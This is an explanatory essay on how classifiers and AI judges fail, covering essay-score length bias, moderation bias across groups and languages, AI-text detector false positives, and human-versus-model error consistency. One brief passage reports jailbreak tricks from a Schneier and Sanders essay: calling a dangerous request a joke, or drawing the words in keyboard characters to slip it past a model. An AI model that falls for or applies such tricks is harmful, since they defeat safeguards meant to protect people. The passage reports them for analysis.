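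Today's language models make the opposite error on these essays. Across the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested, the median correlation between score and length was only 0.42. On a six-point scale, the typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. The best of these models reached an agreement of 0.60, lower than the word-count formula's. The best of four Claude models reached 0.75, but on only 50 essays.

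Whether the models are wrong depends on why human scorers gave long essays higher scores. The models are missing something if longer essays really are better argued, but some of their "errors" are improvements if the scorers were using length as a shortcut. Adding word count to the scores of the three best models raised agreement with the human scorers to 0.758, so length does help predict human scores, but this result doesn't show whether longer essays deserve higher scores.

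*How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) also found that small models give too little weight to length. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found the same on one collection of essays, but on another it found a model slightly more sensitive to length than people were. In *MMReview* (2025), language models reviewing scientific papers gave longer papers higher scores in a way that didn't match human reviewers.

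Scores can rise with answer length even when a classifier isn't using length as a shortcut. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six LLM judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question because those answers covered more of the marking criteria. But one AI model's answers, which were 2.3 times as long as another's, scored an average of 0.868, compared with 0.875 for the shorter answers.

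A shortcut does more damage the more often it misleads. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied LLM judges that compare answers to questions about images, and found that they favour the more informative answer. When this preference was misleading in 32% of cases, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When it was misleading in 50%, they did only slightly better than guessing. A hypothetical judge that is right 90% of the time when the preference helps and 15% when it misleads would score 66% in the first situation and 52.5% in the second. A shortcut can therefore go unnoticed until covariate shift makes misleading cases more common.

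### Equal scores, different classifiers

In the skin cancer example, the training data favoured the bad cue, but training data often favour neither the good cue nor the bad one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. Some of these classifiers may rely on sound features and others on flimsy ones, and their test scores don't show which is which.

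One way to detect this is to train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The models will share a defect if the data push them all towards the same shortcut, but will fail in different ways if the training process is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

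In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues trained one toxicity classifier 40 times with different random seeds and kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. On 34% of the statements in a large dataset, at least two of the 35 gave opposite verdicts. Human annotators had agreed unanimously on some of these statements.

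The 34% includes every statement on which even one version disagreed with the rest. If 34 versions agree and one doesn't, two versions picked at random will disagree only about 6% of the time. The datasets were also deliberately difficult. Even so, the verdict on some posts depended on an arbitrarily chosen number.

Operators who rent a language model don't choose its seed, but a new version from the vendor can change their results in a similarly unpredictable way. The new version may be better in general and still be worse at a particular job. In Rangel and Davalos's essay test, agreement with human scorers fell from 0.60 with GLM-5.2 to 0.50 with its successor, GLM-5.3. MiniMax's newer model also did worse than its older one.

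### What the training data leave out

Developers usually clean their training data, and the cleaning can remove the cases that moderators most need. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* how this happened at TikTok while they were building a model to moderate videos and live streams. The model's first training stage used about a million hours of audio with automatic transcripts. Filters discarded clips if, for example, the language detector and the speech recogniser gave conflicting results or the transcript was repetitive.

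If a type of clip *x* makes up a share *p*(*x*) of traffic and the filters keep a share *s*(*x*) of such clips, its share of the training data is

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*s*(*x*) / *S*,

where *S* is the share of all clips that the filters keep. Suppose 1% of clips contain shouting over loud music, and the filters keep 5% of these and 80% of everything else. Such clips then make up only about 0.06% of the training data. Ye and colleagues say that clean, easily processed clips tend to survive, while noisy and unusual ones disappear, along with clips in less common languages. Developers can give the surviving rare clips more weight, but if the filters removed every example of some type, the only remedy is to change the filters or collect more data.

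This diagnosis comes from people who built a working system, and they don't report how much the filters reduced accuracy. They did measure what can happen when developers optimise for the wrong test. With the same training budget, they compared a mix of data weighted towards transcribing speech with one weighted towards reasoning about sound. The model trained on the first mix made fewer transcription errors, 20% compared with 30% on a multilingual test, so developers choosing by transcription accuracy would have picked it. But it was worse at detecting violations, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.459 compared with 0.565 on sexual content, and 0.517 compared with 0.580 on violence.

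### The classifier shapes its own data

Once a classifier is in use, its decisions affect which examples people label next. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes this effect in systems that suggest products or videos. Users can only react to what the system shows them, so their reactions distort the next training set, and the next test set if developers include those reactions in it.

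A moderation classifier can pass its tests and still fail in use if reviewers label only the posts it flags. Suppose there are two types of violation, with 500 posts of each, and the classifier catches 90% of the first type and 10% of the second. The reviewers' labels will include 450 violations of the first type and 50 of the second. The second type makes up half of all violations but only a tenth of the labelled ones, so the next classifier will have few examples of it to learn from. The current classifier's true recall, the share of violations it catches, is 50%. On a test set built from the labelled posts, its recall would be 100%, because the set contains none of the violations it missed. User reports and random checks of unflagged posts reduce the problem by finding some of those missed violations.

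A language model that works from a written policy doesn't automatically retrain on its own decisions, but its operator can still create a feedback loop by using only flagged posts to revise the policy or choose examples for the prompt.

Users also respond to errors. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. If these speakers give up on the product, the company collects fewer recordings of them, and the next version may be no better. People whose posts a platform keeps removing by mistake might similarly leave or change how they write, though this is an analogy, not a measured effect. Some people also adapt deliberately to avoid detection. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), Zhou, Fathony and colleagues note that this keeps fraud data changing.

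### Why the failures are often silent

A classifier computes its confidence from the item and from weights fixed in training. If a platform changes its policy and nobody updates the classifier, every post gets the same score as before, but the classifier's accuracy falls. A monitor that tracks only inputs and scores can't detect this, so somebody has to label posts under the new policy to measure the drop.

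A classifier can also give high confidence to items unlike those it was trained on. In a simple trained classifier, each cue has a weight, and the score is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*t*)), where *t* is the total weight of the cues present. Suppose "black", "attack" and "kill" each have a weight of 1.5. A comment with one of these words scores 0.82, and a comment with all three scores 0.99. In a chess comment, all three words have the same harmless explanation, but the classifier counts them as separate evidence. The calculation doesn't measure how closely the comment resembles the training data, which contained no chess.

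Xin and colleagues describe a classifier whose failure was hard to detect from its outputs. They trained it to detect toxicity on older news-site comments and tested it on comments from 2017. Its average score and the share of comments it flagged barely changed, and its uncertainty rose only slightly. Yet missed toxic comments rose from about 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments. The failure was small, since the classifier still caught 84.5% of toxic comments, close to the 85% its threshold was meant to achieve.

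Larger shifts can be easier to detect. When Xin and colleagues tested a similar classifier on a collection of deliberately difficult hate speech, it caught only 71% of the toxic examples, but this time its uncertainty rose sharply.

Rerunning the original test doesn't help, because an unchanged classifier will get the same score. Other standard tests may not help much either. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked their 20 models on four established hate-speech benchmarks and found no reliable relationship between those rankings and the models' rankings on the dated Reddit posts, though with only 20 models they couldn't rule out a moderate one.

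Even a guarantee based on fresh labels can hide a failure if it holds only on average across all items. Zhou and colleagues work on a method that gives each item a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one, say, 90% of the time. They imagine a model that has memorised 90% of the items it will be given and learned nothing that applies to the rest. It can meet the guarantee by being right about every familiar item and wrong about every new one.

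## Which groups carry the errors that an average score hides?

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 posts into two categories and gets 900 right, an accuracy of 90%. If 100 of the posts are in a minority language and it gets only 50 of those right, it does no better on them than a coin toss. It gets 850 of the other 900 right, an accuracy of 94.4%. Half of its errors therefore fall on the tenth of posts written in the minority language.

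If a group makes up a share *g* of all items, a fall of *d* points in the group's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by *g* × *d* points. If accuracy for a group with 1% of posts falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary fluctuation.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. A classifier can be 80% accurate for two groups when its errors are mostly removals of harmless posts by one group and mostly failures to remove abuse against the other. An audit therefore has to count false positives and false negatives separately for each group.

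### Posts about minorities

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five moderation services that websites can use to score text: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services more than five million queries drawn from four English datasets. They compared results for posts about eight groups, and half of the posts about each group were hateful.

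Google's service wrongly flagged 39.1% of all harmless sentences in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of veiled hate. But it flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people, and only half of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones (92.5%) were false positives.

Perspective made the opposite error on the same dataset. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless sentences and missed 75.4% of hateful ones. The threshold of 0.5 was part of the problem, because Perspective's scores ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful sentences. It wouldn't have fixed Google's service on HateXplain, a dataset of short posts written by people. For posts about Jewish people, that service ranked a hateful post above a harmless one 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

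Overall, the services flagged harmless posts by Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people most often. They were more likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. Some groups faced both errors. For example, the services flagged neutral sentences containing "gay" but missed veiled abuse of LGBTQ people that used no such word.

Comparisons like these can mislead if the reference labels are less accurate for one group, or if that group's posts are harder to judge. When the researchers reread a sample of 928 false positives, they thought that between 2% and 13%, depending on the service, really were hateful.

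Their second test avoids most of this problem. They took sentences that mentioned a minority, replaced only the word for the group with its majority counterpart (such as "gay" with "straight"), and compared the two scores. The test covered 34 pairs of words and about 35,000 pairs of sentences. For most groups, the minority word raised the hate score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average increase was 0.24 for words in the "gay" subgroup, enough to push many harmless posts over a threshold, and 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Words for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white".

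OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test. Amazon's showed the most, for words that refer to Muslims and Jews, but only in harmless sentences. Google's service had performed badly on posts about Muslims, yet its scores hardly changed with words for Muslims. Other words, such as "Islam", may have caused the poor performance.

The training data is a likely cause. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral minority words were labeled "hateful", and a classifier trained on similar data would learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate. The vendors disclose too little about their training data to confirm this. The results are more than two years old, and the services may have improved since then.

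### Finding the stage where a gap enters

A video classifier runs several programs in sequence, and any of them can put a group at a disadvantage. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt MTikGuard, a published research system (not TikTok's own) that flags TikTok clips unsuitable for children. They ran it on 790 clips: 482 in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 whose language their software couldn't identify. They compared the languages at three stages and counted a difference only if it passed a statistical test.

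In its final verdicts, the system wrongly flagged 16.7% of harmless clips in the unidentified group (2 of 12), 9.9% of Vietnamese ones and 8.7% of English ones. The differences were not statistically significant, but in a simulation, a test on so few clips detected a real gap of this size only about 11% of the time. The result is therefore almost no evidence that the verdicts were fair.

Before deciding, the system converts text and images into numbers, called its internal representation. Subasi and Chudziak trained a simple model to guess each clip's language from these numbers. It did far better than chance with the text numbers but not with the video numbers. This is weak evidence of unfairness, because any program that reads two languages will probably represent them differently. Removing the speech or the on-screen text barely changed the gap in verdicts, while removing the video made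 the system flag every clip.

The clearest difference was at the start of the pipeline. The system joins a transcript of the speech to the on-screen text and keeps only the first 64 "word pieces", the fragments into which language models split text. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, compared with 76.2% for the median English clip. The difference narrowly passed the test.

Subasi and Chudziak blame the way the software splits Vietnamese, which produces 6.9% more pieces per character. That can't be the whole explanation, because the typical Vietnamese clip was about a third longer in pieces. A clip that keeps 57.4% of its text has about 111 pieces, and one that keeps 76.2% has about 84. Most of the difference probably comes from Vietnamese clips containing more text. Subasi and Chudziak found no significant difference in the amount of text, but that doesn't rule out a real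 difference, just as a nonsignificant result doesn't rule one out in the verdicts.

Subasi and Chudziak didn't retrain the system with a longer text limit, though this would be easy to try, so we don't know whether the missing text changed any verdicts. Their method is still useful because it can test the early stages on all 790 clips, whereas only harmless clips count towards a false positive rate. Measuring a false positive rate of about 10% to within three percentage points requires nearly 400 harmless clips from each language.

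### Arabic on Facebook

According to EFF, internal Facebook documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the same percentage to human moderators rather than algorithms.

The 77% figure is also ambiguous. The more plausible reading is that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist were nonviolent, a precision of 23%. If Facebook had instead deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, hardly anyone could have used the site in Arabic. Precision can be that low in any language when terrorist posts are rare, so without an English figure we can't tell from this number how much worse Arabic speakers fared.

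Other evidence does point to a serious problem. Arab News (2021), under the same headline, reports that Facebook found it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. Appealed takedowns aren't a random sample, though, so the error rate across all Arabic takedowns could be quite different. In May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa after its algorithms confused the Jerusalem mosque with a militant group. The University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict* (2025) reports that researchers later examined almost 450 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine and judged that more than half should have stayed up.

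Facebook reported that its tools detected 94.5% of hate speech before users did, but the Middle East Institute pointed out that the company gave no success rates for individual languages.

In March 2026, Meta announced that its newer AI systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and are better at regional slang and code words. This may well be true, since current language models handle many more languages than the classifiers of 2021. But a system can "cover" a language without classifying posts in it accurately. Meta says it tests each model against experienced reviewers and checks for fairness, but the announcement gives no error rates by language and doesn't break down the improvements it reports for scams and sexual solicitation that way. EFF wrote in 2026 that researchers in the region still see too many removals.

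### Detectors of AI-written text

People who write in a second language face a similar risk from detectors of AI-written text. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. By contrast, they made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders, as *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts.

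The suspected cause was perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does writing by people with small vocabularies. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT replace words in the TOEFL essays with more native-sounding ones, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays made the detectors flag more of them.

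*Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) still cites the 61% figure against detectors without mentioning that it is three years old. The best commercial detectors now make far fewer false accusations. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them on 495 passages that 99 people had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, according to The Decoder. Free tools can be much worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (BFI, 2025), a summary of University of Chicago research, reports that open-source detectors flagged up to 78% of human text.

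Epoch AI's test result of zero false positives in 495 is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives the company's own rate as 0.004% and quotes 0.51% for its competitor Turnitin. If a university checked 100,000 honest papers a year, those rates would produce 4 false accusations or about 500. A detector with the 0.51% rate would still have about an 8% chance of producing no false positives in Epoch AI's test.

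These tests also don't report separate results for non-native writers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme and found no evidence that GPTZero had a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. It flagged virtually no essays from the years before ChatGPT. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which Stowe and colleagues tested sixteen detectors and found that English learners' essays were more often labelled machine-written, so the bias seems to depend on the detector.

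Results for academic papers vary even more widely. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available research detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT was released. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector that flags everything probably has a badly chosen threshold, and without papers by native speakers for comparison, these rates don't measure bias. After a professional edited the English, one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% and another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, so authors who pay for editing can't know whether it will raise or lower their score.

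Groups other than second-language speakers are also at risk. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums on Reddit and 1.5% of posts from general ones, though the gap is small and the detector is obsolete. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones said so, but teachers' own suspicions may account for some of that difference.

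Current detectors may pose a greater risk to people who write their own text and then have AI correct or translate it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags are errors if the rules allow AI to polish the language.

In 2026, the machine learning conference NeurIPS allowed authors of position papers, which argue for a point of view, to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs used Pangram to divide each paper into passages of about 100 words and calculate the share that looked AI-written. They rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, normally without appeal, and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule (NeurIPS, 2026). A share of 90% was enough for rejection, and a lower share was enough if, for example, the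 authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it.

The chairs checked for false positives on 159 papers from a similar conference held before ChatGPT, and none had half or more of its passages flagged. They also had AI copy-edit, restructure or translate ten human-written passages, and Pangram flagged none of the results. This is hard to reconcile with the 64–80% above, though the two tests may have counted different verdicts as a flag. Ten passages are too few to resolve the discrepancy, and the chairs didn't report results separately for non-native authors. An author who wanted to contest a flag needed a version history from before the AI edits, which someone who followed the rule might not have kept.

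ICLR was more cautious in 2026. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, it used detectors only to pick out papers for its chairs to examine. In schools, Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers regularly used detectors, and Goldbach warns that a student can be accused on a detector's score alone. Giving up detectors doesn't remove the risk. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied used none, yet its staff gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, and they were often wrong about which ones were.

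### Equal error rates or equal precision

A detector with the same error rates for every group can still treat groups unequally in another sense. In the 2025 admissions data, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Suppose these are the true shares of applicants who used AI, and that a detector catches 90% of users and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants in both groups. The table shows the result for 1,000 applicants from each group.

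| | International | Domestic |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 693 | 386 |
| Honest applicants | 307 | 614 |
| AI users flagged | 624 | 347 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 15 | 31 |
| Precision | 97.6% | 91.9% |

An honest applicant in either group has a 5% chance of being flagged. But 8.1% of flags on domestic applicants are wrong, compared with 2.4% of flags on international applicants.

Writing the earlier formula for precision as odds shows why. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the odds that a flag is correct are

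*b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*.

If *r* and *f* are the same for two groups but *b* differs, the odds that a flag is correct must also differ, unless the detector has no false positives and its flags are always correct. To lower precision for international applicants to 91.9% while still catching 90% of users, the detector would have to flag 55 of the 307 honest applicants in that group instead of 15, a false positive rate of 18%. Equal precision would then make honest international applicants more than three times as likely to be falsely accused.

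The conflict is small when the detector is very accurate. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be above 99.8% in both groups. Content moderation is harder because violations are rare. The classifier in the earlier examples would have a precision of 49% in a language where 1% of posts violate the rules, and 8.7% in a language where 0.1% do.

The operator therefore has to choose which inequality to accept, and the choice should depend on what happens to people who are flagged. If they are punished, I would put equal false positive rates first, because an honest person's risk of being wrongly flagged shouldn't depend on how many others in their group cheat.

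When a classifier only sends posts to a reviewer, equal precision across languages matters more, because precision determines how much of the reviewers' time goes to harmless posts in each language.

Hartmann and colleagues compared error rates, but they couldn't have found a conflict between equal error rates and equal precision in their datasets. Half of the posts about every group were hateful, and when base rates are equal, equal error rates also produce equal precision. A platform that repeats their audit on its own traffic would also need to estimate each group's real base rate.

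## Do classifiers and people make the same mistakes?

A classifier and a human reviewer can each misjudge 10% of posts and still be wrong about entirely different posts. This matters because people designed breaks, second readers and spot checks to reduce human errors, and these safeguards may not work for a classifier's errors.

In January 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI systems and people often make different mistakes. People's mistakes tend to cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People also do worse when tired and will often admit to not knowing. Safeguards can therefore target the mistakes people are likely to make, as when casinos rotate their dealers and hospitals count surgical instruments. According to the essay, language models' mistakes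 seem random and are spread evenly across topics, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Models also give wrong answers as confidently as correct ones.

Schneier and Sanders concede that people share some of these odd behaviours. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it also changes people's answers to opinion polls. Models tend to give familiar names, perhaps as people favour whatever comes to mind first, and some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules would work on people too, such as saying the request is only a joke. But one group got dangerous questions past a model by drawing the words with keyboard characters, which wouldn't work on a person.

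The essay contains no measurements, and its claim about topics doesn't fit current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. On the original questions, before the researchers added variants, the models got 98% right in mathematics and symbol manipulation but only 83% in vision. People did better in vision (84%) than in mathematics (76%).

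The researchers' choice of questions probably exaggerates this reversal. They kept only questions that at least one strong model had got wrong. An arithmetic question has to be fiddly for such a model to get it wrong, which makes it harder for people too, but the model may get even an easy question about a picture wrong.

The evidence supports the essay better within a topic. Each question came in four closely related versions, and a model that failed one version was only slightly more likely than usual to fail another. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-version groups with any failure had failures on just one version. This pattern would surprise most users, because a person who can count the mugs in one picture can nearly always count them in the next.

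### How to measure shared mistakes

Two judges who are both right 90% of the time will agree often even if they have nothing in common, because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to correct for this. It ignores what the judges answered and records only whether each was right or wrong on each item:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

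Observed agreement is the share of items on which both judges are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were independent. A κ of 1 means the judges err on exactly the same items, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

Suppose a person and a classifier each judge the same 100 posts, with these results:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
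|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 4 | 6 |

The person and the classifier agree on 82 of 100 posts. The person is right 90% of the time and the classifier 80%, so if their mistakes were independent, the expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This gives κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31.

The highest possible κ here is 0.62 rather than 1, because even if the classifier failed on all ten posts that the person got wrong, it would still make ten further errors of its own. A low κ may therefore partly reflect a difference in accuracy. When two judges are equally accurate, κ equals the ordinary correlation between their successes.

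The measure is also noisy, because it depends on a small number of errors. With 100 posts, the 95% interval around a κ of 0.31 runs from roughly 0 to 0.6. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the gap between people and machines in published comparisons is probably real, but that κ is too unstable to rank models.

### Distorted images

Much of the work on error consistency concerns image recognition. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) had 19 people and 58 models sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog" and "boat". They used six unusual distortions, one of which covered the photographs with small patches of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best person. Yet error consistency (κ) between models and people was only 0.15 to 0.45 (the paper's main text gives 0 to 0.4), about the same as for older, weaker models. Li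 and colleagues infer that the models improved by using different cues from people. When patches hid about 90% of the object, some models still named it, probably from what remained of the background.

That range isn't as low as it looks, because a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. The most accurate model scored 67.5% and the average person 47.0%, so κ between them couldn't have exceeded about 0.60. The experiment can't show how similar two people's errors are, because only one person saw each distorted image.

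In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people's and classifiers' errors by reanalysing an older image collection in which four people judged each type and level of distortion. They ranked the distortions by how far people's accuracy fell, rather than by a technical setting such as the amount of blur, so that they could compare errors at similar levels of difficulty.

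On mildly distorted images, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, as if the distortion had made the picture look like something else. Models sometimes gave that wrong answer too. On heavily distorted images, people's errors varied more from person to person, and on the worst ones everyone was guessing, so comparing errors was uninformative.

No image model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's. Models trained on pictures paired with text were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small local patterns, made more human-like errors than vision transformers on mildly distorted images, but less human-like errors on severely distorted ones. However, the models are several years old, and naming animals and vehicles is very different from judging whether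 a post is hateful.

### Fake photographs as evidence

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, studied a task closer to moderation. They collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators produce 1,200 imitations. They showed 136 people 20 images each, half of them real. Four models, which newer versions have since replaced, judged all 1,400 images.

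People were right 64.8% of the time and called real photographs fake about as often as they called fakes real. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they missed 56% of the fakes, and 94% of those from the hardest generator. People and models also had trouble with different subjects. People rejected 51.3% of real receipts, often because of creases and warping that real receipts have, while the best model was right on 90% of the images of receipts and lists. All four models confidently called one fake real, but a person spotted it, reasoning that nobody would plate burnt toast with fresh tomatoes.

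The correlation between any two models' successes was between 0.66 and 0.84. Between people and a model it was only 0.26 to 0.34.

Much of the correlation between models comes from the choice of images. All four models accepted every real photograph, caught nearly all of one generator's fakes and caught hardly any of another's. A rough calculation from the published detection rates gives a correlation of about 0.6 for two average models, and about 0.2 for a person and a model, even if their errors were otherwise independent. The models therefore all tend to label an image real unless something is clearly wrong with it, but the evidence that they share more specific errors is weaker.

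The figure for people is also uncertain. Among the fakes that people saw, each had fewer than two judges on average, and having so few judges lowers a correlation. Tan and colleagues don't report how well one person's errors predict another's.

Combining the models would have helped little. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, so flagging every image that any model flagged would have caught only 61.2%, compared with 57.8% for the best model alone. Combining the models with people could help more. On 18.8% of images, most people were right and most models were wrong, and on 10.4% the reverse was true. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2%, so a perfect method of choosing between them would be right on 84.8% of images, compared with about 74% for the majority of people alone.

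Tan and colleagues didn't test such a method. Part of it would be easy, because whenever a model called a photograph fake in this test, it was right. Photographs that people call fake and the models call real would be harder, because it is common for the people to be wrong about them and also common for the models to be wrong.

### Do the machines show any doubt?

The photograph study also tests Schneier and Sanders's claim about confidence. People and models rated their certainty from 1 to 7. People's accuracy rose from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7. The models chose 6 or 7 for at least 87% of images, and their more confident answers were right less often. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65% at level 5 to 29% at level 7.

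This comparison is unfair to the models, though. They saw six fakes for every real photograph, while people saw equal numbers of each, so a model that confidently answered "real" was usually wrong. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.20 for people, 0.54 for GPT-5.1 and 0.32 for Gemini 3 Flash. If the models had seen equal numbers and been just as confident, the gap would have been roughly 0.30 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 would still have been overconfident, but Gemini 3 Flash's gap would have been about the same as people's.

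The models' ratings also contained more information than their verdicts. When Tan and colleagues ranked images by verdict and confidence together, Gemini 3 Flash's ranking put a fake above a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. An operator could set a lower threshold on that ranking to catch more fakes.

Words of doubt are another possible sign of a mistake. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right, so we don't know whether a hedge is a useful warning.

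### Reviewing scientific papers

Knowing whether a verdict was right or wrong reveals little about how a judge went wrong. The peer-review study by Kim and colleagues, cited earlier on how little human reviewers overlap, also measured the quality of each criticism. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields. Some criticisms came from the papers' original human reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers, which could search the web and open the papers' data and code.

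The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those rated above 0, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The composite is the share of criticisms that were correct, rated 2 for significance and supported by enough evidence. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer.

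| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated human reviewer on the composite measure, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models' scores did not differ significantly from that reviewer's. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the reviewer did, but their correct criticisms were more often important.

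The models may have benefited from a limit of five criticisms per paper. Human reviews contained 8.8 on average, including remarks about typos. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a handicap for AI, but a reviewer allowed only five points will probably leave out the trivial ones, which raises the composite. GPT-5.2 did less impressively when the scientists compared whole reviews. They judged it at least as good as the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers. Their ratings were also somewhat subjective, since two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance 59.9% of the time.

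About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. The AI reviewers repeated each other far more than people did, with an overlap of 21% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3% between pairs of people, so a panel of AI reviewers is less useful than it might seem. Shared instructions and the five-point limit may explain some of this overlap, since reviewers who list only the main problems are more likely to list the same ones.

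The scientists' comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. Three of them account for 137 of the 260 critical comments.

The most common mistake, with 54 comments, was misjudging what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 applied a general standard of good science when it criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The criticism was accurate but irrelevant. An expert explained that the collaboration keeps such material inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to release it.

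Another 46 comments objected to excessive demands, in which the AI reviewers exaggerated minor issues or asked for work beyond the paper's scope. As with field norms, the reviewer had noticed something real but misjudged how much it mattered.

The remaining 37 comments were about criticisms that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the study described the correction in detail, with an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the length of the material. When the text, supplements and code exceed what a model can process at once, the system summarises what it has read so far and loses details.

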